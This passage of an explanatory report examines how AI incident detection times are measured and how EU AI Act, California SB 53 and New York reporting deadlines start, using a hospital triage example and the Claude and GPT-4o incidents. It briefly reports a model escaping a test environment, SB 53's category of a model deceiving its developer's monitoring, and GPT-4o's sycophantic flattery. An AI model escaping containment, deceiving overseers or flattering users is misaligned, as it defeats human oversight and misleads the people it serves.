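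This helps the supporters of targets, because improvements in detection can be far larger than 10 per cent. A hospital that repairs a broken alert or starts checking scores against outcomes might cut its detection time for some faults from two weeks to a day. By the same kind of calculation, a tenfold reduction would show up with about ten incidents before the change and ten after, if detection times varied as much as Company B's durations. If they varied as much as the hospital's three in March, it would take about 45 before and 45 after. At three incidents a month, that is two and a half years, by which time the hospital would probably have replaced the model.

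Pooling data between hospitals would be faster, but it would work only if all of them chose start dates the same way and looked equally hard for hidden faults. Otherwise, a hospital with thorough audits would look worse than one with none. The simulation also assumes a log-normal distribution, which the VOID's 2022 report found at some companies but not others.

Splitting incidents into groups, as Blameless recommends, makes the averages easier to interpret. The hospital could report crashes separately from wrong scores, or faults that staff found separately from those that patients found. But each group then has even fewer incidents, which makes its average less reliable.

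Nash would rather put the effort into studying individual incidents. For managers who insist on numbers, Nash suggests counting the people and teams involved in each response, the staff who read the reports, and the near misses the organisation caught. Investigators of the triage fault would ask why nobody opened the email of 9 March, which no average can show. An investigation would be less useful to a regulator that wants to compare 50 hospitals, and it too can begin only after someone has found the fault.

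### Survival curves and onset periods

Medical researchers often have to measure how long an event takes to happen when some people in the study have not yet had it. They use survival curves, which show the share of people who still have not had the event at each point in time. A survival curve for detection would show the share of incidents still undetected after a day, a week or a month.

A simple average has to leave out incidents that are still open or treat them as if they had ended on the day data collection stopped. *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, an analysis of how long businesses take to recover from disruptions, instead records each incident still open on its cut-off date of 30 June 2024 as having lasted at least until then, which statisticians call right-censoring.

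A survival curve works for recovery times because a business knows which incidents are still open. An undetected AI fault has no entry in a hospital's records, so a curve drawn from them would fall to zero as if staff had found every fault. Methods for truncated data can correct for some of the missing recent incidents, but only for delays shorter than the period the records cover. For example, a hospital with two years of records cannot use them to estimate how many faults take three years to find.

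Another remedy is to group incidents by when they began and update each period's figures as more are found. Suppose five incidents begin at the hospital in the middle of every quarter. Staff find four of them after six hours and the fifth after 300 days. The table shows the MTTD for each quarter's incidents as the hospital would calculate it on four later dates.

| Incidents that began in | 31 December | 31 March | 30 June | 30 September |
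|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,445 hours | 1,445 hours | 1,445 hours | 1,445 hours |
| April to June | 6 hours | 1,445 hours | 1,445 hours | 1,445 hours |
| July to September | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1,445 hours | 1,445 hours |
| October to December | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1,445 hours |

The later columns show that performance had not changed since the spring, though a board that read only the first column would see a dramatic improvement. With this layout, the hospital can mark recent quarters as incomplete and compare them with earlier quarters at the same age.

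The share of incidents that staff found within 30 days also takes a long time to become final, because the total rises whenever staff find an older incident. For April to June, the number found within 30 days is final at four by the end of July, but the total can still change. In December the hospital would report four out of four, and by March it would have to correct this to four out of five.

Grouping incidents by onset therefore makes the hospital wait about ten months in this example, and it requires a believable start date for every incident. The April start date for the interpreter problem is only an estimate from the September audit, so that problem might belong in a different quarter. Faults that nobody finds never appear in the table.

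### Planting faults to test detection

A more direct method is to create a fault deliberately and time how long staff take to notice it. The hospital could send records of invented patients through the triage model with their blood results replaced by normal values. It would keep these records out of the real queue so that they do not affect anyone's care. The testers know when each fault began and which faults staff missed, so they can include the missed ones in the calculation.

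Survival curves work properly here. Suppose the testers plant ten faults. Staff find four after one day and two more after five days. The testers then withdraw two of the remaining faults on day seven, because they need the test system for something else, and leave the last two running until day 30. Staff find one of these on day 20. At each detection, the analyst multiplies the share still undetected by the fraction of running faults that staff did not find:

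- after day 1, the share is 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent;
- after day 5, it is 60 per cent × 4 ÷ 6 = 40 per cent;
- after day 20, it is 40 per cent × 1 ÷ 2 = 20 per cent.

The curve shows that half the faults are found within five days and about a fifth remain hidden after 20 days. The average for the seven detected faults would be 4.9 days, but that figure leaves out the other three. The true mean for all the faults can't be calculated because the test ended before staff found the last one.

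Planted faults also make it harder to cheat, provided that someone outside the monitoring team runs the tests and keeps the schedule secret. The team then no longer decides when an incident began or what counts as one. If staff know that a test is due in the first week of each month, they will read their alerts more carefully that week.

Estimates from a small number of planted faults are still rough. If staff find 15 of 20 within a month, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 51 and 91 per cent. But the hospital can plant more faults to get a better estimate, which it can't do with real incidents.

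Some routes to detection are hard to test this way. A doctor noticed the triage fault because real patients were sicker than their scores suggested, but no doctor can see an invented patient deteriorate. The test could therefore make detection look slower than it is. It could also make detection look faster, because testers tend to plant faults they already know how to describe, which monitors are most likely to catch. Before September, nobody at the hospital would have thought to plant a fault that affected only patients who speak through an interpreter.

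## Legal deadlines that start when the provider knows

The main laws on AI incidents limit how long a company may take to report an incident after learning of it, but not how long it may take to learn of it. On the simplest reading, no deadline applied during the fortnight in March when the hospital's triage model was failing and nobody knew. A deadline applied only to the eight days from 16 March, when the safety team recognised the fault, to 24 March, when the supplier notified the regulator.

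There are good reasons to regulate only the period after a provider learns of an incident. A regulator can often prove when the provider learned of it, because staff leave emails, tickets and meeting minutes. It is much harder to prove when a silent failure began, and a provider facing a fine would dispute the date. A limit on detection time could also punish a provider for missing a fault that no reasonable monitoring would have revealed.

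A detection target can discourage audits, but a deadline that starts when the provider learns of a fault does not. If an audit uncovers a 300-day-old fault, the provider still has the full reporting period.

### What Article 73 requires

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The hospital is a deployer, and its supplier is the provider. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national body that enforces the rules.

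A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the consolidated text of July 2026, gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The two-day limit starts only once somebody has detected the incident, so it is not a 48-hour target for detection.

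All three periods are maximums. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A supplier that knew by 17 March that its release had caused the triage fault would therefore struggle to justify waiting until 24 March, even though 15 days had not passed. It could have sent an incomplete report immediately and completed it later.

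The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued for consultation in September 2025, treats a malfunction as the cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The causal link can be indirect. In one example, which is close to the hospital's case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users.

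Under these rules, the dosing error was not a serious incident, because the patient never took the tablets. The delay for the woman with sepsis probably was one, because the draft counts a life-threatening illness or a longer hospital stay as serious harm.

If a high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the rules for medical devices cover other harm. If the triage model is a device, the supplier would not report the woman's case under Article 73, but it might have to report the model's low scores for patients who speak through an interpreter, because these could amount to discrimination. The rest of this section assumes that the model is not a device.

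Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authority before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause of the incident. The European Commission's draft lists software updates among the alterations to consider. The supplier delivered its corrected release on 23 March, one day before it notified the regulator, so the authority could object that the supplier had changed the evidence first.

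### When a provider becomes aware

The approach depends on the date of awareness, yet the European Commission's draft repeats the words "becomes aware" without defining them. It also does not explain when a provider becomes aware, although Latvia's central bank says in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that it does.

Suppose the hospital told its supplier about the triage fault on 17 March. The 15-day limit could start on any of several dates, and the table shows the last day to report for each.

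| Possible moment of awareness | Date | Last day to report | Report of 24 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see that the woman with sepsis is gravely ill | 5 March | 20 March | Four days late |
| The monitoring tool emails its warning | 9 March | 24 March | On the last day |
| The safety team concludes that the model is at fault | 16 March | 31 March | Seven days early |
| The hospital tells the supplier | 17 March | 1 April | Eight days early |

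If the woman had died on 5 March, the 10-day limit would have applied, and the report would have been on time only under the last two readings.

The argument for 16 or 17 March rests on the definition of a serious incident as a malfunction that leads to harm. Someone who knows about the harm but not the malfunction arguably doesn't know about a serious incident. On 5 March, the staff knew only that a patient had become very ill.

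But the wording of the deadline suggests that a provider can be aware of an incident before anyone has established its cause. Article 73 requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link "and, in any event," within 15 days of awareness. If awareness required an established link, the report would always be due immediately and the 15 days would have no purpose. Awareness probably requires some reason to connect the harm to the system, but not proof. This would rule out 5 March as the date of awareness, but the provider was arguably aware in the days before 16 March, when a doctor was already noticing odd cases.

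A strict regulator could treat a provider as aware of any warning that reached its systems, even one in an unopened email. This would give providers a reason to read their alerts, but also a reason to switch off monitors that send too many. Without a definition of "aware", a provider can't tell whether its regulator will take this approach.

Article 73 also leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. It refers to when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The hospital's knowledge might start the supplier's deadline, or the phrase might cover only cases where the hospital has to report because it can't reach the supplier. The European Commission's draft mentions only the provider when it restates the 15-day and 10-day limits, which favours 17 March.

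In this example, counting from when the hospital knew instead of when the supplier knew changes the deadline by one day. The difference could be much larger with a slower hospital, so under the draft, deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

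### Deadlines in other laws

European security laws already set reporting deadlines this way. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers the cybersecurity of important services, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. If a high-risk system on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses already falls under an equivalent reporting duty, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

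General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. If such a model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk, its provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* shows that the deadlines in the reporting template for these models match those for high-risk systems, except that providers must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

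In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, report that OpenAI told European regulators about the incident. They argue that it was reportable under the AI Act but that similar future incidents may not be.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise the law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

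- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

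The last category does not require anyone to have been harmed, so SB 53 covers some events that Article 73 excludes. It also shows a weakness of deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring, the developer doesn't know there is anything to report.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to thresholds for critical harm: at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. Neither state's law covers a hospital's triage model unless the model's developer also builds frontier models and the fault meets the definition.

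| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days | Same |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
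| EU template for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Disruption of critical infrastructure; cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |

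The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but all of them start with somebody's knowledge. None depends on when the incident began.

### When the European rules apply

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

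The main duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the categories the AI Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

Sources differ on whether the reporting duty was also postponed. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which postpones only three sections of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which belongs to Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date, but Latvijas Banka gives the later dates, in December 2027 and August 2028.

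The practical difference may be small. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until they apply, a provider can argue that it legally has no high-risk system and so has nothing to report under Article 73. A cautious provider could report anyway, but it may have trouble finding the right authority. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up their market surveillance authorities, and Data Protection Report wrote in July that most would miss the deadline.

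If the hospital's model was in use before the relevant date, the AI Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A fault like the one in March could therefore occur in 2029 without creating any duty to report under Article 73.

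The guidance is also late. The AI Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but even the draft came out after that date. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft, and no final version seems to have followed. The Commission can still add a definition of awareness before most of the high-risk duties begin.

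### A provider that monitors less

The main objection to these deadlines is that a provider can comply with them by finding out about incidents late. Suppose two providers sell the same faulty triage model, each to a hospital that sees 150 emergency patients a day.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the model's scores | Every week | Once a year |
| Finds the fault after | 7 days | 300 days |
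| Patients scored by then | 1,050 | 45,000 |
| Reports after a further | 20 days | 10 days |
| Meets the 15-day limit | No | Yes |

Only supplier A has missed the deadline, even though the regulator hears from it 27 days after the fault began and from supplier B only after 310 days. Supplier A still deserves criticism for taking 20 days to report the fault once it knew. But if supplier B stopped checking altogether, it might never have to report anything.

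Defenders of the approach can reply that other parts of the AI Act deal with poor monitoring. The most relevant is Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on each system's performance after sale, throughout its lifetime. A provider with no monitoring would breach this duty even if every report it sent was on time.

Article 72 constrains supplier B, because a regulator could reasonably find a yearly check too infrequent for a model that decides how soon emergency patients see a doctor. It is a weaker constraint on a supplier that checks every month, because it requires monitoring to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks but sets no detection time for judging whether a month is too long. That supplier can say that it followed its plan, and the regulator would have to argue that the plan was inadequate.

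The AI Act originally required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding EU rule, with a template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use them to suggest how often providers should check each kind of system, or to ask providers to set their own detection targets, but guidance does not bind providers as an implementing act would.

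Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has already published its own guide to monitoring plans. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide recommends tracking indicators continuously, sending automated alerts when they change, and testing performance and accuracy at regular intervals. Supplier B would have found its fault much sooner by following this advice. AESIA says that regular tests make it possible to find problems quickly, but Mondaq's account gives no figure for how quickly.

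#### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor high-risk systems on the basis of the systems' instructions for use. Doctors and nurses see patients whom the supplier never meets, so their monitoring could reveal faults that the supplier's own data would not. At the hospital, a doctor who had some odd cases led the safety team to the fault.

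But the provider writes the instructions. If the instructions only require the hospital to check that the model is running, a hospital that follows them could miss two weeks of wrong scores without breaching its duty to monitor the system. The hospital's duty to report a serious incident to the provider begins only when it has "identified" one, so that duty also depends on someone noticing the incident.

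Another part of Article 26 sets a lower threshold. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system's use. A regulator could apply this to what the hospital should have concluded from the evidence, not only to what it did conclude. The hospital would then have had to act on the warning of 9 March if anyone had opened it. The email went unread, which makes the case harder, but a regulator could ask why nobody was responsible for reading it.

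Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. These logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they may be deleted before anyone discovers the incident. The audit in September could still use logs from April to examine the interpreter problem. If the hospital had held its audit in December, it could lawfully have deleted the April logs by then.

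#### The duty to investigate

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate a serious incident, assess its risks and take corrective action "without delay". This duty applies after the incident is reported, so it does not help find unreported incidents or require the provider to investigate an unexplained drop in urgent scores.

These duties narrow the gap but don't close it. If a regulator learns that a provider barely monitors its systems, it can punish the provider. Punishing a provider whose monitoring is merely slow is harder. The Commission's reporting template helps, because providers use it to report when each incident started and when somebody detected it. A regulator who received supplier B's report could see the 300 days between those dates and demand the supplier's monitoring plan.

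A legal definition could go further by treating a provider as aware once it should have known about the fault. Supplier B could then not rely on its yearly schedule. But regulators would have to decide when a competent supplier would have found the fault, which is close to setting a detection time for each case after the event. They would lose some of the certainty that makes awareness an attractive trigger for the deadline.

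### Harms that never count as an incident

A provider may know all the facts about a harm and still have no duty to report it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident to people with more authority, such as a regulator. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, some of them real, involving cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; psychological harm; and interactions among AI agents.

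They found that a criterion works only if there is already a definition that covers the harm and data that show whether it has occurred. The trigger, which compares the data with a threshold, comes last. Suppose the hospital wants to escalate any case in which the triage model treats a group of patients unfairly. If its records do not show who spoke through an interpreter, the trigger will never fire for the interpreter problem, however good the threshold is.

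Gomez and colleagues identify two design patterns that lead to under-detection in current frameworks, including the AI Act and SB 53. One is assessing each incident separately. Suppose 12 patients a day speak through an interpreter, and the model's low scores make each of them wait an extra 20 minutes. Over 150 days, 1,800 patients lose a total of 600 hours, but each delay may be too short to count as serious harm to health.

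The AI Act's category for fundamental rights might still cover this example. The European Commission's draft would limit that category to significant interference with rights on a large scale, and its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. But if the model delayed all patients equally, it would not discriminate, and the same number of lost hours might never become reportable.

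Looking for separate events can miss harm that comes from a lasting condition. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm that builds up as people interact with AI systems. It may affect a population for years without an event that anyone would file as an incident. A deadline that starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident never starts for such harm, even if the provider's own research shows the harm clearly.

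They propose to borrow a method from financial services and monitor such conditions against a tolerance, which is the most harm that should be allowed. The hospital might decide, for example, that patients who speak through an interpreter should wait no more than five minutes longer on average than other patients with similar symptoms. If the difference reached six minutes, the hospital would have to escalate it, even if no single patient had been seriously harmed. This would give a lasting harm something like a date of awareness, but only if somebody measured the waiting times.

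Ten incidents are enough to show that these gaps exist, but too few to estimate how many real incidents fall into them. Gomez and colleagues also wrote the criteria they tested, so a regulator applying the AI Act might do better or worse.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) similarly object that the Commission's draft assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple causal link. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement, and to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market value within minutes. In such cases, each provider might truthfully say that its own system had worked as designed.

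The monitoring duty in Article 72 covers part of this problem. It requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. A provider could therefore discover a harmful interaction through this monitoring and still be unsure whether it had a serious incident to report.

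## When an AI incident began

A regulator can object that a fault went unnoticed for 300 days only if somebody can say when the fault started. For the triage model, the hospital could defend at least five starting points, which give times to detect of between seven and 14 days.

### Five possible starting points

| Onset | In the triage case | Time to detect | Suits | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
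| Fault introduced | 2 March | 14 days | Releases and other changes with a timestamp | Critics of the provider, because it usually gives the longest time |
| First wrong output | 3 March | 13 days | Counting the people affected | Neither side |
| First harm | 5 March | 11 days | Legal duties that depend on harm | The provider, because harm often comes late |
| Quality crosses a tolerance | 3 March | 13 days | Gradual decline | Whoever sets the tolerance |
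| Failure first recognisable | 9 March | 7 days | Judging the staff who watched the system | Organisations with few monitors |

The release date is the easiest to prove because it is in the release log, but a fault can have no effect for months. If the supplier had shipped the broken link in January and the hospital had connected its laboratory only in March, counting from the release would add two months to the detection time when the fault affected no one.

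An incident begins with the first wrong output that a working version of the model would have got right. That output is hard to find because a model that is right 94 per cent of the time gets about nine of the hospital's 150 daily patients wrong even when nothing is broken.

Dating an incident from the first harm fits the definitions in the AI Act and the OECD's work, but the date then depends on which patients happen to arrive at the hospital. The first harm can also come after detection. If the only patient harmed had been a man the model scored as routine on 15 March, and his condition had worsened on 20 March, the hospital would by this measure have detected the incident four days before it began.

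Draft EU guidance on Article 73 gives some support to more than one of these dates. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), an Italian website's copy of the draft, lists both "misclassifications" and "significant drops in accuracy" as examples of incidents or malfunctions. An incident could start with a single wrong score under the first example, while the second needs a threshold for what counts as a significant drop.

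The last row of the table depends on what the hospital should have been watching. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a failure "incidental" if a monitor could have caught it but nobody had installed one, and "structural" if no signal available from the system could have revealed it. The monitoring tool flagged the triage fault on 9 March, but the fault was incidental, because a simple check on the incoming data would have shown on 2 March that every patient suddenly had normal blood results. Counted from 2 March, the time to detect is again 14 days.

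Measuring from an installed monitor's first alert also rewards a hospital for not installing one. Without its monitoring tool, the hospital's first recognisable sign would have been the doctor's odd cases, and its time to detect would have fallen from a week to a few days. The stricter standard avoids this, but people can dispute which signals were available. In Bajaj's example of a structural failure, a contributor found a bug in a widely used library for training models by comparing the code with a published specification, which anyone could have done earlier.

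### Gradual drift

A model can also get worse without breaking. Suppose the mix of patients slowly changes, and the triage model's accuracy falls from 94 per cent by 0.1 percentage points a week. The hospital accepts accuracy of 90 per cent or higher. Accuracy reaches that level in week 40, and staff notice the decline in week 44, when accuracy is 89.6 per cent.

| Chosen onset | Week | Time to detect |
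|---|---|---|
| Drift begins | 0 | 44 weeks |
| Fall is recognisable in one week's results | 15 | 29 weeks |
| Accuracy crosses a tolerance of 92% | 20 | 24 weeks |
| Accuracy crosses a tolerance of 90% | 40 | 4 weeks |
| Accuracy crosses a tolerance of 89.5% | 45 | No incident yet |

The hospital could hardly have acted in week 1, when the drift caused about one extra wrong score among 1,050 patients. Even if staff learned the right answer for every patient, chance alone would move the weekly accuracy up or down by about 0.7 points (one standard error). Accuracy takes about 15 weeks to fall by twice that much. If the hospital checked only 100 patients a week, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and accuracy would not fall by two standard errors until about week 48.

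The four-week figure is therefore fairer to the staff, but it leaves out most of the damage. By week 44, the drift has caused about 1,016 extra wrong scores, about 840 of them before accuracy fell below 90 per cent. Each percentage point by which the hospital loosens its tolerance also cuts its time to detect by ten weeks. The moment accuracy crosses the tolerance is a reasonable onset for drift only if the hospital sets the tolerance beforehand and publishes it with the result.

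Finding the week of the breach also requires data that arrive late. According to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), methods that track accuracy need cases with known answers, so they suit retrospective analysis or scheduled audits better than real-time monitoring.

### Upstream changes, group statistics and single actions

Sometimes an AI incident begins with a change made by an outside provider. A hospital, for example, might use a provider's language model to draft discharge letters. On 1 May the provider updates the model without telling anyone, and some letters begin to leave out changes to patients' medicines. A family doctor complains on 21 May. Based on the provider's records, the time to detect is 20 days, but the hospital's release log doesn't show the update.

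Bajaj classes such a silent update as a form of model drift, because to the operator the model seems to change by itself. Rereading old letters might turn up the first omission on 4 May, which would make the time to detect 17 days. The hospital could get a better date by running the same few test cases every morning and saving the answers. Recording both dates would be fair, since the hospital controls how soon it notices a change but not whether the provider announces one.

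The interpreter problem is difficult in a different way because no single score shows it. Suppose the model used to rate 20 per cent of patients who speak through an interpreter as urgent and now rates 15 per cent. With 12 such patients a day, it takes about 250 patients, or three weeks, before the fall reaches two standard errors. The count of people affected should still start from the first unfairly low score, but a hospital that took three weeks to notice the problem would have done about as well as it could with so few patients a day.

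An agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, can fail in a single moment. If the hospital's booking agent cancels 40 appointments at 2.10 a.m. on 3 June and staff notice at 8.10 a.m., the time to detect is six hours. Most of the rules give the same start time because the wrong output and the start of the harm coincide. The exception is the rule that counts from the introduction of the fault. On 3 April, somebody may have given the agent permission to cancel appointments in bulk, and counting from then gives 61 days. That permission was a hazard from the start, but nothing went wrong until the agent misused it.

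### Claude's degraded answers

Records of real incidents are less tidy. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error begins to send about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
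| Early August | Users start to report worse answers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration begins to corrupt some outputs, for example with Thai characters in English answers |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing words triggers a hidden compiler bug |
| 28 August | The corruption ends for the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints spike |
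| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and rolls back the word-choice code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic rolls back the word-choice code for Opus 3 |
| 16–18 September | The routing fix reaches the remaining platforms |
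| 17 September | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |

The detection date is also uncertain. According to the postmortem, the investigation began in late August, but a 9 September notice on Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the start to "last week", which would be the first week of September. For the routing error, 29 August is a reasonable early date for detection, and 4 September is the latest possible date because Anthropic must have known of the error before it deployed the fix.

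| Bug | Onset | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Fault introduced, 5 August | 24 to 30 days |
| Routing error | Sharp worsening, 29 August | 0 to 6 days |
| Corrupted output | Fault introduced, 25 August | At most 8 days |
| Word-choice bug, Haiku 3.5 | New code deployed, 25 or 26 August | At most 9 or 10 days |
| Word-choice bug, Haiku 3.5 | Hidden bug already present, December 2024 | At most 8 or 9 months |

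The routing error was already giving users worse answers on 5 August, and users whose requests reached a wrong server were likely to be sent back to it. Anthropic also plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems to catch errors of this kind. In Bajaj's terms, that makes the failure incidental, and the detection time that best reflects Anthropic's monitoring is 24 to 30 days. Anthropic could still defend 29 August, when the problem worsened, as the onset, because the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

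December is a much weaker start date for the incident. That month, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. The compiler bug was present from then on, but the workaround happened to keep it from affecting users until engineers removed the workaround in August.

In an earlier notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic dated one part of the episode, the trouble with Opus 4.1, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August (56.5 hours). It blamed a software rollout that it had since reversed. If the reversal ended the trouble, Anthropic recognised this part within 56.5 hours, while the older routing error continued.

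### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI found a fault in its GPT-4o model much faster. An April 2025 update made the model, which powered ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Some expert testers feel that the model's behaviour is slightly off, but formal tests and a trial with a small number of users look good |
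| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear to OpenAI, which changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback had reached free users by 29 April and was due to reach paying users later that day.

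OpenAI took three days to detect the problem, counting from the start of the rollout, or two days counting from its completion. Both figures leave out the trial, in which some users had probably already received flattering answers. The testers also had doubts before launch, so counting from the first recognisable sign would give more than three days, though OpenAI doesn't say how many more.

The other definitions of onset do not give a start date. OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, so there was no tolerance to cross. Its account raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but neither that account nor Anthropic's postmortem dates any specific harm.

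OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, refers only to "last week's" update. A company whose staff relied on ChatGPT would have needed OpenAI's second explanation to learn when the change was made.

### Estimating the start afterwards

Both companies could identify the day their faults began because the faults came with changes they had made. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a timestamped record of every change, including model updates, fine-tuning, new safety layers and new access to tools. Even so, the postmortem dates the word-choice code to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

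If several changes happened close together, investigators can replay the logs. At the hospital, they would run each day's saved patient records through a version of the model known to work, and look for the first day its scores differed from the saved ones. This requires the inputs, outputs, model version and settings, all of which Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to record. The fault must also recur when the same input is run again. Anthropic's word-choice bug could affect one answer to a prompt but not the next. Its behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, and they never reproduced it on Sonnet 4.

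Without a suspicious release, investigators can look for the date on which the data changed. An alarm alone doesn't provide this date, as Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, point out: it shows at most that something changed earlier. Their method works with any alarm system. It takes each date before the alarm and tests whether the data fit an old pattern up to that date and a new one afterwards. It discards the dates that fail the test, and the remaining dates form a confidence set for the true start:

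P(true start is in the set | the alarm came after a real change) ≥ 95%

The condition is necessary. Saha and Ramdas prove that if a detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, no set of dates before its alarm can have this guarantee for every alarm, because a false alarm has no earlier change to find.

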